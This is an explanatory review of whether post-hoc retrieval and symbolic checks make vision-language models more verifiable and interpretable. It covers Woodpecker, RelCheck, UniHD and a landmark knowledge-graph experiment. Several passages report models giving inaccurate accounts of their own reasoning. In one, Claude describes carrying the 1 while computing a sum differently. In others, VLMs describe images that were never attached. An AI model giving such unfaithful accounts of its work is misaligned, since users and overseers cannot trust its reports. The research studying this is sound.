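# Whether retrieval and symbolic checks applied after the answer make vision-language models more verifiable and interpretable

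## What a check after the answer is, and what it is said to achieve

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about them and draft reports on X-rays. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and researchers call a statement a hallucination if neither the image nor the known facts support it. One response is to leave the model as it is and add a post-hoc check, which here means any retrieval or computation that a system applies to the model's output. Retrieval means looking up existing text or facts in an outside source. In a post-hoc check, another program tests the answer against something outside the model and in some systems rewrites it. These systems differ mainly in what they check against, which may be an object detector, a store of facts, a collection of documents or a set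 of logical rules.

Builders of these systems tend to promise both that readers can verify the answer more easily and that they can follow how the system reached it. The two promises are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A traveller uploads a photograph of an old fort and asks what it shows. The model replies, "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Dhaka."

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

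*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the three parts that most VLMs have. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts each vector into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches the same way it processes the words in the question. Some developers instead train the whole model from scratch, as *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes of Google's Gemini.

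The answer comes out one token at a time. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) gives the step as a formula:

$$z^{(n)} = \arg\max_{z}\; p\left(z \mid z^{(<n)},\, x_v,\, x_t\right)$$

Here $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ is the user's text and $z^{(<n)}$ is everything the model has written so far. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and starts again, until it produces an end marker or hits a length limit. (Many systems draw at random from the probabilities instead of always taking the top one.)

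The model predicts each word from the image, the question and the words it has already written. It may write "Dhaka" because the gate in the photograph resembles pictures of Lalbagh Fort in the training data, because the traveller's question mentioned Bangladesh, or because it has just written "Lalbagh Fort", which "Dhaka" often follows. The finished sentence is the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from it why the model wrote "Dhaka".

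A model's answer reveals little about whether the model used the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with no images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, even beat radiologists on a held-out test by more than 10% on average. The accuracy figures are partly due to flaws in the benchmarks, whose wording gives answers away. The descriptions are harder to explain away, since Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between what models wrote about real pictures and what they wrote about absent ones.

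By checking the answer against the photograph, the traveller can catch much of what Bai and colleagues classify as object hallucination. They divide it into objects that are not there (a moat, say), wrong attributes (a green wall) and wrong relations (a visitor described as on the wall who is really standing beside it). But "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Dhaka" identifies a particular place and gives its location, and someone who has never heard of the fort can't tell from the photograph whether either is right.

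### Help before, during and after the answer

*Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Davis, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to give a VLM outside help while it is in use rather than during training. The searches returned 2,312 papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored these for relevance, and the reviewers went through the 616 that remained and kept 264. The review has since appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

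They sort the papers by when the outside process runs. In early fusion, it runs before the model starts. For example, a system might search an encyclopedia for Mughal forts and add the results to the prompt with the traveller's photograph. In middle fusion, it runs while the model is working, as when the model calls a search tool halfway through and continues with the result. In late fusion, their name for the post-hoc check, it runs after the model has written its sentence about Lalbagh Fort, and that sentence triggers it.

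A check after the answer can use retrieval, symbolic computation or both. With retrieval, the system uses the model's answer as a query. It searches for passages with a similar meaning, or looks up facts about the things the answer names, and uses what it finds to support or correct the wording. With symbolic computation, the system writes a short program to test the answer, passes the answer to a logic engine that looks for contradictions, or calls a specialised tool. A few systems combine the two by translating the output into a logical formula, fetching relevant facts and using a reasoning engine to derive the result. The review cites six systems for retrieval, roughly two dozen for symbolic computation and only two for the combination. Its category is broader than checks, since it includes Neural-Symbolic VQA, a 2018 system that computes the answer by running a program over a description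 of the scene and so has no earlier answer to test.

Davis and colleagues make a strong case for late fusion. A VLM is good at producing a plausible first answer, which narrows the work that follows. The system only has to check whether one fort stands in one city, rather than gather everything about forts. Unlike the neural network, the outside component has exact memory and explicit logical constraints, and an editor can add a new fact without retraining anything. Symbolic steps can "act as explicit checks or provide traceable reasoning paths", so the reviewers consider late fusion particularly well suited to improving reliability and interpretability. They write that hybrid systems in general let users trace how an answer came about and why it is right or wrong, and that on many tasks these systems consistently outperform purely neural ones that use similar amounts of computation.

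The review concedes in a single sentence that the method depends mainly on the first output, which may misguide later steps if it is too vague or incorrect. If the model had told the traveller "This is an old fort", the system would have had no name to look up. If the model had named the wrong fort, the system would have looked up that fort and found accurate information about it. Vague or incorrect answers are the ones people would want a check for.

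The claim that people can trace how these systems reach their answers also goes further than the evidence, and rests mostly on what the designs make possible. Davis and colleagues report that few benchmarks systematically measure both whether a system's answers are correct and whether people can interpret how it got them. They write that realising the promise of traceable steps will take dedicated effort.

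Newer benchmarks have started to score both the answer and the evidence for it, though they test models rather than checks applied after the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 200 questions about detailed photographs and had annotators draw a box around the smallest region that settles each one. They then tested models that can zoom in, comparing the zoomed region with the box. This tests grounding, which means tying a phrase or claim to a particular region of the image or to a source. On the questions that required reasoning, DeepEyes zoomed in every time and answered 60% correctly, but in more than half of those correct answers (33% of all the questions) it had zoomed in on the wrong place. Mini-o3 found the right region but answered wrongly on 28% of the questions. The scoring is lenient because a crop passes if it contains the box, even if it covers nearly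 the whole picture.

Scoring written reasoning is harder than scoring a crop. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer, into steps that report what is in the image and steps that draw inferences. Other VLMs then judge the reports against the image. *SpatialChain* (2026) compares the reasoning a model writes for yes-or-no questions about spatial relations with a reference chain built from human annotations of the scene. It draws no conclusions about faithfulness from the overlap in wording, because a model can score well simply by writing in the style of the reference.

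### Knowledge graphs, symbolic checks and missing facts

A knowledge graph is a store of facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka). The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines it most simply as a graph whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent the relationships between them. A symbolic check uses explicit rules, a program or a logic solver, and gives the same result each time for the same formal input. To check the traveller's answer against a graph, a system extracts the fact from the sentence and looks for a match. The lookup is exact, but it is of little use if the fact was extracted badly, which is a particular risk when another neural model does the extraction.

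If the system finds no match, it needs a rule for what the absence means. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, explain the two traditional rules. The closed-world assumption treats whatever the database does not state as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Their example is a small graph about Marie Curie that records her Polish citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Physics but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Under the closed-world assumption, a system using this graph would correctly answer that she was not an Australian citizen, but it would also wrongly answer that she did not win the chemistry prize. Under the open-world assumption, it would avoid that mistake but could never answer "no".

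The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a company's list of its own employees, but much less so for large graphs compiled from the web, which hold only a small part of what is true. Suppose such a graph lacks the location of Lalbagh Fort. A closed-world check would reject the model's correct sentence, and the system might then replace it with a wrong one, an error called a miscorrection. An open-world check would not reject the correct sentence, but it would not reject "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Karachi" either.

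### Truth, testing and the trace

A checked answer raises three separate questions: whether the claim is true, whether a person can test it, and whether the trace (the record of intermediate steps left by a system or a check) shows how the model reached it.

An answer is verifiable if someone can test its claims against evidence with reasonable effort. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and illustrates it with a maze. Finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long search, but if an AI system draws a path, a person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. A path that does cross a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. How verifiable an answer is depends on the task and on who is testing it.

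A system is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches an answer. An explanation or citation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also recommend measuring faithfulness in degrees, because every explanation simplifies and a perfectly faithful one will probably never exist.

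Suppose that the photograph does show Lalbagh Fort, so the answer is true. The system finds (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka) in its graph and reports a match. The traveller can confirm in seconds that the fort is in Dhaka, and can check the picture against other photographs of the fort. But the trace contains a lookup made after the model wrote the answer, so it will not reveal whether the model got the name from a hint in the traveller's question.

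Suppose instead that the photograph shows Lahore Fort, another Mughal fort, in Pakistan. The model writes the same sentence, and the system finds the same fact and reports the same match. The fact is true of Lalbagh Fort, but the answer is false, and the system misses the error because its check doesn't examine the photograph. If the photograph is a close-up of a few weathered bricks, the sentence may well be true, but the traveller has no practical way to find out.

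A wrong answer can also come with a faithful trace. A simple program could replace the model, comparing the traveller's photograph with a labelled collection and printing the label of the closest match beside the matching picture. Given a photograph of Lahore Fort, it prints "Lalbagh Fort" and shows the picture it matched. The trace fully explains the error, and the traveller may quickly notice that the two pictures show different forts.

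A post-hoc check nearly always leaves a record of what it did, and that record can be perfectly faithful to the check. If the check rewrites the answer, the record also accounts for the change. It does not show how the model arrived at its first wording. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether to accept the answer, and Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to that decision. Jacovi and Goldberg make a related point with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would give them an entirely false account of the model's reasoning.

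An obvious way to find out how a model reached its answer is to ask it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares such an account with the model's actual computation in a simple case without images. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked for its method, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do in school. The sum was right, which anyone can check, but the account did not match how Claude had computed it.

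For VLMs, the evidence comes from changing the input and observing the output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) edits photographs to remove a single object, such as a backpack, and measures how much a model's answer probabilities shift. Across eight open models, the written reasoning did not reliably mention the objects that mattered. It could leave out an object whose removal shifted the probabilities a lot and mention one whose removal had little effect. Explanations written after the answer tracked the shifts better than reasoning written before it.

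Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on what they report about their own use of evidence. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster and predicted what it would answer with both. When the researchers then supplied both, the answer changed for 70.1% of the films in the median case, while the median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% on each of the four tasks. The film figure is somewhat inflated because adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. The prompt had also told the models that repeating an answer was normal, which may have discouraged them from predicting changes. But actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons when the researchers reworded the prompts for two of the models, including one version without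 that remark. A line-by-line check of a model's explanation may find that every line is true of the picture without showing which lines, if any, produced the answer.

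## Checking a description with an object detector: Woodpecker and RelCheck

An object detector takes the name of an object and marks where it appears in a picture. It can therefore check some of what a VLM writes without access to how the VLM produced it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built a system around such a detector and describe it as the first to correct a VLM's visual hallucinations after the fact. The VLMs they corrected are long out of date, but the design is still in use. Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, keep most of that design and add evidence about how the objects in a picture are arranged.

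### From a caption to a corrected caption

One of Yin and colleagues' examples is a photograph of an elephant. The VLM's caption describes the elephant walking on dirt ground with "a blue bag and a tire nearby", but the photograph shows two tires.

Woodpecker works on a caption in five stages. First, a language model (GPT-3.5-turbo) lists the objects in the caption, here the elephant, the bag and the tire. Second, each object gets a standard question about whether it is in the picture and how many times, and the language model adds questions to suit the caption, such as what colour the bag is. Third, two vision models answer the questions. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any object name instead of a fixed list, draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each match, and the number of boxes gives the count. BLIP-2, which gives short answers to questions about images, answers the questions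 about colours, actions and positions. The fourth stage turns the answers into statements, for example that there are two tires. Fifth, GPT-3.5-turbo receives the caption and the statements, with instructions to change as little as possible and to put the coordinates of the boxes after each object's name.

The corrected caption mentions two tires and gives a box for each. This makes the caption easier to verify, because anyone with the photograph can quickly check the correction by looking inside the boxes. But the detector drew the boxes after the VLM had written its caption, so they do not show why the VLM wrote "a tire".

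A deletion is harder to confirm than an addition, because when Woodpecker removes an object from a caption, there is no box to look into and the reader has to search the whole picture. The detector also misses objects that are present and finds objects that are absent. *CutPaste&Find* (2025), which introduces a rival system, gives an example in which Woodpecker denies that a photograph contains a sports ball when it does. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports that Grounding DINO works well when the object is known to be in the picture but otherwise tends to find things that are not there. Its false boxes often give a reader very little to check, because they are large and take in most of the objects in the image (*Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, 2024).

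### What the two benchmarks measure

Both systems are tested on POPE and MME, two sets of yes-or-no questions about photographs. Every question in POPE, which comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), is about whether an object is in the image ("Is there a chair in the image?"). The usual version, as described in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. It has six questions about each photograph, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. POPE has three settings, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. In the random setting, they are any objects missing from the photograph. In the popular setting, they are the missing objects most common in the whole collection, and in the adversarial setting, they are those that most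 often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. A model that answers from habit will do worst in the adversarial setting, where the absent object is one that would usually be there, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen.

Woodpecker and RelCheck use four of the many abilities that *MME* (2023) tests: existence, count, position and colour. Each picture has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for each ability is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50 for the first percentage and 0 for the second.

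### Four models and a dummy

Yin and colleagues tested four VLMs on a reduced version of POPE, with 50 photographs and 300 questions per setting. These are their results in the random setting, in per cent. Recall is the share of the objects present that the model correctly identifies as present.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67 | 85.33 | 34.67 | 77.33 |
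| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00 | 86.33 | 94.67 | 78.00 |
| Otter | 72.33 | 86.67 | 91.33 | 78.67 |
| LLaVA | 86.00 | 87.67 | 84.00 | 78.67 |

The models began 31 points apart in accuracy and finished within about two points of each other. Their recall converged too. Before correction, MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for most of the objects that were present and mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" for nearly everything, but afterward they answered "yes" for almost the same share of the objects present. This is what one would expect if the detector's answers mostly replaced the models' own. LLaVA, the best of the four, gained five correct answers out of 300, with thirteen more on absent objects and eight fewer on present ones. In the popular and adversarial settings, LLaVA started with the highest accuracy of the four and ended with the lowest.

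In an experiment on MME, Yin and colleagues replaced the VLM with a dummy that answers "Yes" to every question, turned its answers into full sentences and ran them through Woodpecker. The dummy never looks at the pictures and would get half the questions right. After correction, it got 79.2% right. Woodpecker also adds bounding boxes by the same procedure whatever produced the sentence, so both the accuracy and the boxes reflect the checker far more than the model. A reader who saw only the corrected answers could easily mistake the dummy for a model that had examined the pictures.

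Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4V rate longer descriptions for accuracy and detail on a ten-point scale. LLaVA's accuracy rating rose from 7.1 to 7.8 and its detail rating from 7.1 to 8.6. The detail ratings are weak evidence of better descriptions, because GPT-4V gave higher ratings for the boxes themselves. It raised the elephant caption's detail rating from 6 to 9 and cited the boxes as the reason.

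Woodpecker raised the models' total scores on the four MME abilities from between 280 and 448 to between 528 and 572, out of 800. Most of the improvement was in counting, colour and, for the weaker models, existence. LLaVA and Otter each gained less than two points on position. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is poor at judging positions and that GPT-3.5-turbo could not work them out from box coordinates.

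### How objects stand to each other

Patil and colleagues designed RelCheck to fill this gap. If a cat is wearing a hat and the VLM writes that the cat is holding it, Woodpecker can confirm the cat, the hat and the hat's colour without correcting "holding". RelCheck keeps Woodpecker's first four stages, replaces some of the models with newer ones, and gives the corrector two more kinds of evidence.

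One is a scene graph, which has the same subject-relation-object form as a knowledge graph but describes a single picture. A neural network called RelTR produces it from the image alone, without seeing the caption. For the cat it returns (cat, wearing, hat) with a confidence of 0.82. The other is geometric and needs no neural network beyond the detector. If $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the coordinates of a box's centre, on a scale from 0 to 1 that starts at the top left, the rules for two boxes $i$ and $j$ include:

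$$\text{left-of}(i,j):\; c_{x,i} < c_{x,j} - T \qquad\qquad \text{above}(i,j):\; c_{y,i} < c_{y,j} - T$$

The margin $T$ is 0.08, so the program reports no relation between objects that are nearly level. Under a third rule, one object is on or inside another if its box lies within the other's, with a 5% tolerance. This check is symbolic, but it is limited to two dimensions, so it cannot determine whether a car is in front of or behind a hydrant.

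The corrector, GPT-5.4, receives all the evidence ranked by trust. Counts come first, at least where objects are sparse, followed by answers about attributes, the scene graph and then the geometry. It returns the new caption and a list of edits, each tagged with the kind of evidence behind it, the specific contradiction and a confidence level. In one example, LLaVA places a car to the left of a fire hydrant, but the boxes put it to the right, so RelCheck changes "left" to "right" with a geometric tag. A final filter rejects corrections that change fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters, to prevent trivial edits and wholesale rewriting. The lower limit seems unfortunate in a system that corrects relations, because it would block a change from "in" to "on", which alters only one character.

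These tags make the correction easier to audit than Woodpecker's free rewriting. A person can apply the rule to the two boxes and check whether the edit follows. But the tag is GPT-5.4's own account of why it made the edit, and such accounts can be wrong. The record also helps locate errors inside the checker. On eight position questions where Woodpecker was right and RelCheck was wrong, Patil and colleagues found that the geometric program had produced the correct relation but the corrector had not applied it.

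Patil and colleagues rebuilt Woodpecker with the same detector and ran both systems on LLaVA v1 13B, a model from 2023. On MME's four abilities, the uncorrected model scored 293.3, Woodpecker 585.0 and RelCheck 630.0. Position accounts for 31.7 points of RelCheck's 45-point lead over Woodpecker. The two systems tied on counting, as expected, because neither the scene graph nor the geometry is used to count objects. On POPE, RelCheck's accuracy was 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than Woodpecker's.

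RelCheck's lead over Woodpecker on position is smaller than the scores suggest. It answered only five more of MME's 60 position questions correctly, and the rest of the gain comes from counting pictures with both answers right. Over all 240 questions, the systems disagreed on 35, with RelCheck correct on 21 and Woodpecker on 14. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. A fairer test of the new evidence keeps the corrector the same. With GPT-5.4 as the corrector, the score was 580.0 with Woodpecker's evidence alone, 618.3 with the geometry added and 630.0 with both additions. Patil and colleagues report that the overall change is statistically significant (p = 0.025). The geometry supplied evidence on 52 of the 60 position questions and almost none of the others, so it probably helps with left and right.

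### Claims that never reach the detector

Woodpecker tests only what its language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, writes questions about, and the prompts limit those questions. They restrict the list of objects to concrete ones that the caption describes "in a certain tone", and they exclude from questioning any part of a sentence that expresses doubt with a word such as "maybe" or "likely". If the elephant caption had ended with "and maybe a second elephant behind the trees", Woodpecker would have left that phrase unchanged, even if the photograph showed no trees.

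Skipping hedged claims makes some sense, because a claim that something may be there is hard to prove false, but it also leaves any errors in them uncorrected. A developer could train a VLM to write "likely" more often, and Woodpecker would then find fewer errors in captions that were no more accurate. Readers also couldn't tell an unchecked phrase from one that passed.

The prompts also rule out questions that are only about scenes or places and questions that require complex reasoning. Given the traveller's sentence, "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Dhaka", Woodpecker might confirm that the picture contains a fort, but it cannot find out which fort it is.

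Objects that the detector misses cause a different problem. When Grounding DINO finds no hydrant, Woodpecker records that there is no hydrant, and Patil and colleagues describe RelCheck as answering "no" in such cases whatever the VLM had said. This closed-world assumption, that anything undetected is absent, produces a miscorrection whenever the detector misses a real object. For claims about relations, a missed object can instead leave an error uncorrected, such as a wrong claim about left and right, because the geometric program has no box to compare. Patil and colleagues name this as RelCheck's main limitation.

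### When a check does more good than harm

A check that fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how good the answers were to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the check fixes and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the check is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)f$$

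This is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)f > ah$, which is the same as

$$a < \frac{f}{f+h}$$

As a model improves, the check has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could make wrong. Above the break-even point on the right-hand side, the check does more harm than good.

The Woodpecker rerun in *RelCheck* provides enough data to estimate $h$ and $f$. On adversarial POPE, accuracy rose from 0.622 to 0.804 while recall fell from 0.982 to 0.792. In 1,000 questions, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent, uncorrected LLaVA would be right on 491 of the present objects and 131 of the absent ones. After correction, it would be right on 396 and 408. The check therefore made 95 of the 622 right answers wrong and fixed 277 of the 378 wrong ones, which gives $h \approx 0.15$, $f \approx 0.73$ and a break-even point of about 0.83.

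The estimate assumes balanced questions, which fits the published precision figures. It also counts only net changes. If Woodpecker spoiled some right answers about absent objects while fixing wrong ones, both rates would be higher than estimated and the break-even point would be lower, though not below 0.76, its value if Woodpecker had fixed every wrong answer.

The weakest assumption is that the rates stay the same across models. The same calculation on Yin and colleagues' adversarial results gives a break-even point of 0.83 for mPLUG-Owl, 0.88 for Otter and 0.89 for LLaVA. It gives no useful limit for MiniGPT-4, which had no net losses. These figures can only place the break-even point somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9.

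Newer models fall in or above that range without any correction. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on adversarial POPE. The models' accuracies ranged from 81.1% to 88.6%, and 16 of the 17 were above 83%. On the easier random setting, *Revisit What You See* (2025) gives 94.5% for an uncorrected InternVL3-8B, compared with 87.8% for the best corrected result in either *Woodpecker* or *RelCheck*. Correcting a model that accurate with the 2023 checker would very likely lower its accuracy.

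A better checker would move the break-even point, but the gain should still shrink as first answers improve. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows this pattern with a method that has Qwen2.5-VL-7B look at the image again instead of using a detector. Accuracy rose 4.7 points from 75.9% on the adversarial questions and 2.8 points from 86.3% on the random ones.

Labeling errors in POPE make all these figures less certain. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel the photographs. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those with the answer "no", only 1.7% had the wrong label. In one "yes" question, a mouse and keyboard count as a laptop. If a VLM says "yes" to the laptop and the detector correctly finds none, the change counts as a miscorrection, so some of the estimated harm is probably not real. Label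 errors matter most for good models, which make few mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that can answer after a single view of the picture, and 234 of those answers were wrong by POPE's labels. By the corrected labels, 137 of them are right and 41 are dropped as ambiguous.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) read the same outputs of LLaVA-1.5-7B in two ways. The first method compared the probabilities of two spellings of "yes" and "no" that the model never produces in that position, and the second included the spellings it does produce. The adversarial F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1 with the first method and 82.2 with the second. Five of the six papers they surveyed report improvements smaller than this 6.1-point difference. This is less of a problem for the comparisons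 in *RelCheck*, which all use the same method of reading answers.

### Measuring both kinds of error directly

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of net changes by scoring a checker on individual claims. The system, UniHD, splits a response into claims and uses a VLM to choose the tools for checking each one. Grounding DINO looks for objects, a text reader finds writing in the image, and a web search looks up facts. For attributes such as colour, the system just queries the same VLM again. The VLM then uses all the evidence to label each claim as hallucinated or not, with a written reason. UniHD does not rewrite the response.

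With GPT-4V as the judge, UniHD caught 85% of the false claims about images and wrongly flagged 22% of the true ones. If a system changed every flagged claim, and each change made a false claim true or a true claim false, it would break even when 79% of the claims were true to begin with. Without the tools, but with two worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4V still caught 80% of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 22% of the true ones. Chen and colleagues show one failure in which a tool supplied wrong evidence and another in which the evidence was right but GPT-4V didn't change its initial answer.

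*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran UniHD on descriptions by newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, UniHD caught 77% of false claims and wrongly flagged 20% of true ones, again giving a break-even point of 0.79. OmniHallu's own system combines several VLMs with a detector and uses GPT-5.2 to weigh the results. It caught 81% and wrongly flagged 17%, for a break-even point of about 0.82. So two years of better components have not reduced false alarms much. Many of the remaining errors on images involved small or partly hidden objects, which detectors often miss.

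### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no published test of Woodpecker or RelCheck on a VLM from 2025 or 2026. Even recent work on detector checks tends to use old models. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested their check on LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-4. They argue that a single detector score is poor evidence because it ranks possible matches and doesn't give the probability that the object is there. Their method prompts the detector with four wordings for each object and checks whether the boxes land in the same place. It then adjusts how likely the VLM is to answer "yes" or "no" instead of overruling it, so a confident correct answer may survive a bad detection. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on "popular" questions and 3.2 on "adversarial"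 ones.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how ten VLMs, most of them from 2025 and 2026, respond to a detector's evidence. They edited 118 photographs to remove an expected part of an object, such as a drain hole, and asked whether the part was visible. After each model answered, they showed it a simulated detector result that correctly reported no detection, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 57.6% to 64.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 75.4% to 82.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 70.3% to 66.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen 3.5 Plus gained the most, rising from 48.3% to 73.7%. Eight of the ten models were still below 75% after seeing the detector result.

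These models judged whether to revise their own answers, whereas Woodpecker passes the evidence to a separate corrector, which may be more likely to accept it. Some distrust of the tool is also reasonable, because when Guo and colleagues ran real detectors on the photographs, the detectors did no better than the VLMs. OWLv2 mistook the hole in a drinking fountain's spout for the missing drain hole, and YOLOE found only about 70% of the parts in the unedited pictures, even at a very low threshold.

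The clearest count of gains and losses on newer models comes from *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), which uses no detector and checks objects while the caption is still being written. The system stops the VLM at each new object and prompts it to say whether the image contains that object. It combines the answer with signals from inside the network, and if the object looks doubtful, it backs up and writes something else. In captions for 500 COCO photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned 1,212 real objects and 313 hallucinated ones, excluding some known scoring mistakes. With the system set to reject 20% of mentions, 67 hallucinations remained and 47 real objects were lost. At 35%, only 14 hallucinations remained, but 189 real objects were lost. The stricter setting therefore removed 53 more hallucinations but lost 142 more real objects, between two and three for each extra hallucination removed.

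## Correcting captions with a knowledge graph: the landmark experiment

An object detector can confirm that a photograph contains a fort, but the fort's name and city have to come from another source. In *Beyond Generation*, Hossain (2025) takes them from a small, hand-made knowledge graph of landmarks and uses it to correct captions that a VLM has already written. The main example is Lalbagh Fort, chosen because openly available datasets seldom include such sites. There is a good case for adding outside facts. In *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on 1,152 images of Bengali culture and concluded that the main obstacle was missing cultural knowledge, not just difficulty in tying words to the picture.

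### From the caption to the graph and back

The system has five stages. First, Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small VLM with about two billion parameters, writes a caption. Hossain found that roughly 69% of the entities (named things) in these captions were wrong or invented.

Second, a standard text-analysis program called spaCy picks out the names in the caption and sorts them by type. In Hossain's sample output, it labels "the Lalbagh fort" as a facility, Dhaka and Bangladesh as places, and "UNESCO World Heritage Site" as an organisation.

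Third, the system looks for each name in the graph. If it finds no exact match, it uses a small neural network to convert the names into vectors and find the closest one. It treats a name as verified if the confidence score is at least 0.85, and as a potential hallucination otherwise.

Fourth, the system checks the relationships between the verified entities. Hossain prints four facts from the graph: Lalbagh Fort is located in Dhaka, Dhaka is the capital of Bangladesh, the fort's landmark type is "historical building", and its religious structure is "mosque". Confirming that the fort is in Bangladesh takes two of these facts and a rule such as

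$$\text{located in}(x,y)\;\wedge\;\text{capital of}(y,z)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{located in}(x,z)$$

Hossain calls this multi-hop reasoning because the system moves through the graph from one fact to the next. The system then writes a report listing confirmed facts, discrepancies and confidence scores.

Fifth, the system adds the corrected entities to the VLM's prompt and has it write the caption again.

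Hossain describes the first hop as recognising entities from visual inputs, but spaCy extracts them from the caption. The matching and the fact check also use only text. Hossain doesn't say whether the VLM receives the photograph again when it rewrites the caption. If it does, it might detect a mismatch between the two.

The graph can also be wrong. Hossain defines the "religious structure" relation as linking a building to its architectural type, which would make Lalbagh Fort a mosque, but the fort is a walled complex that contains a mosque, a tomb and a governor's residence. If a caption called the whole fort a mosque, the system could confirm the claim and record an exact match.

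### Three ways to write down the facts

Hossain compares three formats for the graph's facts. Triples state each fact separately. The hierarchy is an indented outline, with Dhaka under the fort and Bangladesh under Dhaka. Bullet points list the attributes of each entity, one per line.

| Format | Entity accuracy | Fact verification rate | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.2 |
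| Hierarchy | 78.1% | 73.2% | 4.1 |
| Bullet points | 65.7% | 61.8% | 4.3 |

Entity accuracy sounds like a score for the caption, but it measures how well the system sorts the names in it:

$$\text{entity accuracy} = \frac{\text{entities matched} + \text{hallucinations caught}}{\text{all entities in the caption}}$$

If a caption contains one correct name and three invented ones, and the system matches the first and flags the rest, entity accuracy is 100%. The fact verification rate is the share of the caption's claims that the system correctly verifies, including those about locations, attributes and relationships. Coherence is a human rating of how fluently the caption reads, so a false caption can score well.

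The hierarchy did best on both accuracy measures. Hossain finds it especially useful for locations but suggests that it restricts the model's wording, which would explain the lower coherence score. The coherence score is only 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference too small to mean much without knowing how much the raters disagreed.

The hierarchy may have led partly because it had more facts to match, not only because of its layout. In Hossain's printed samples, the hierarchy contains all four facts, while the triples omit the landmark type and the bullet points omit the link between Dhaka and Bangladesh. The full versions may differ in the same way.

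### From 55 hallucinated entities to 38

Hossain's main test used 100 images. The original captions contained 55 hallucinated entities and the corrected ones contained 38. That is a 30.9% reduction, although Hossain reports 31.8%.

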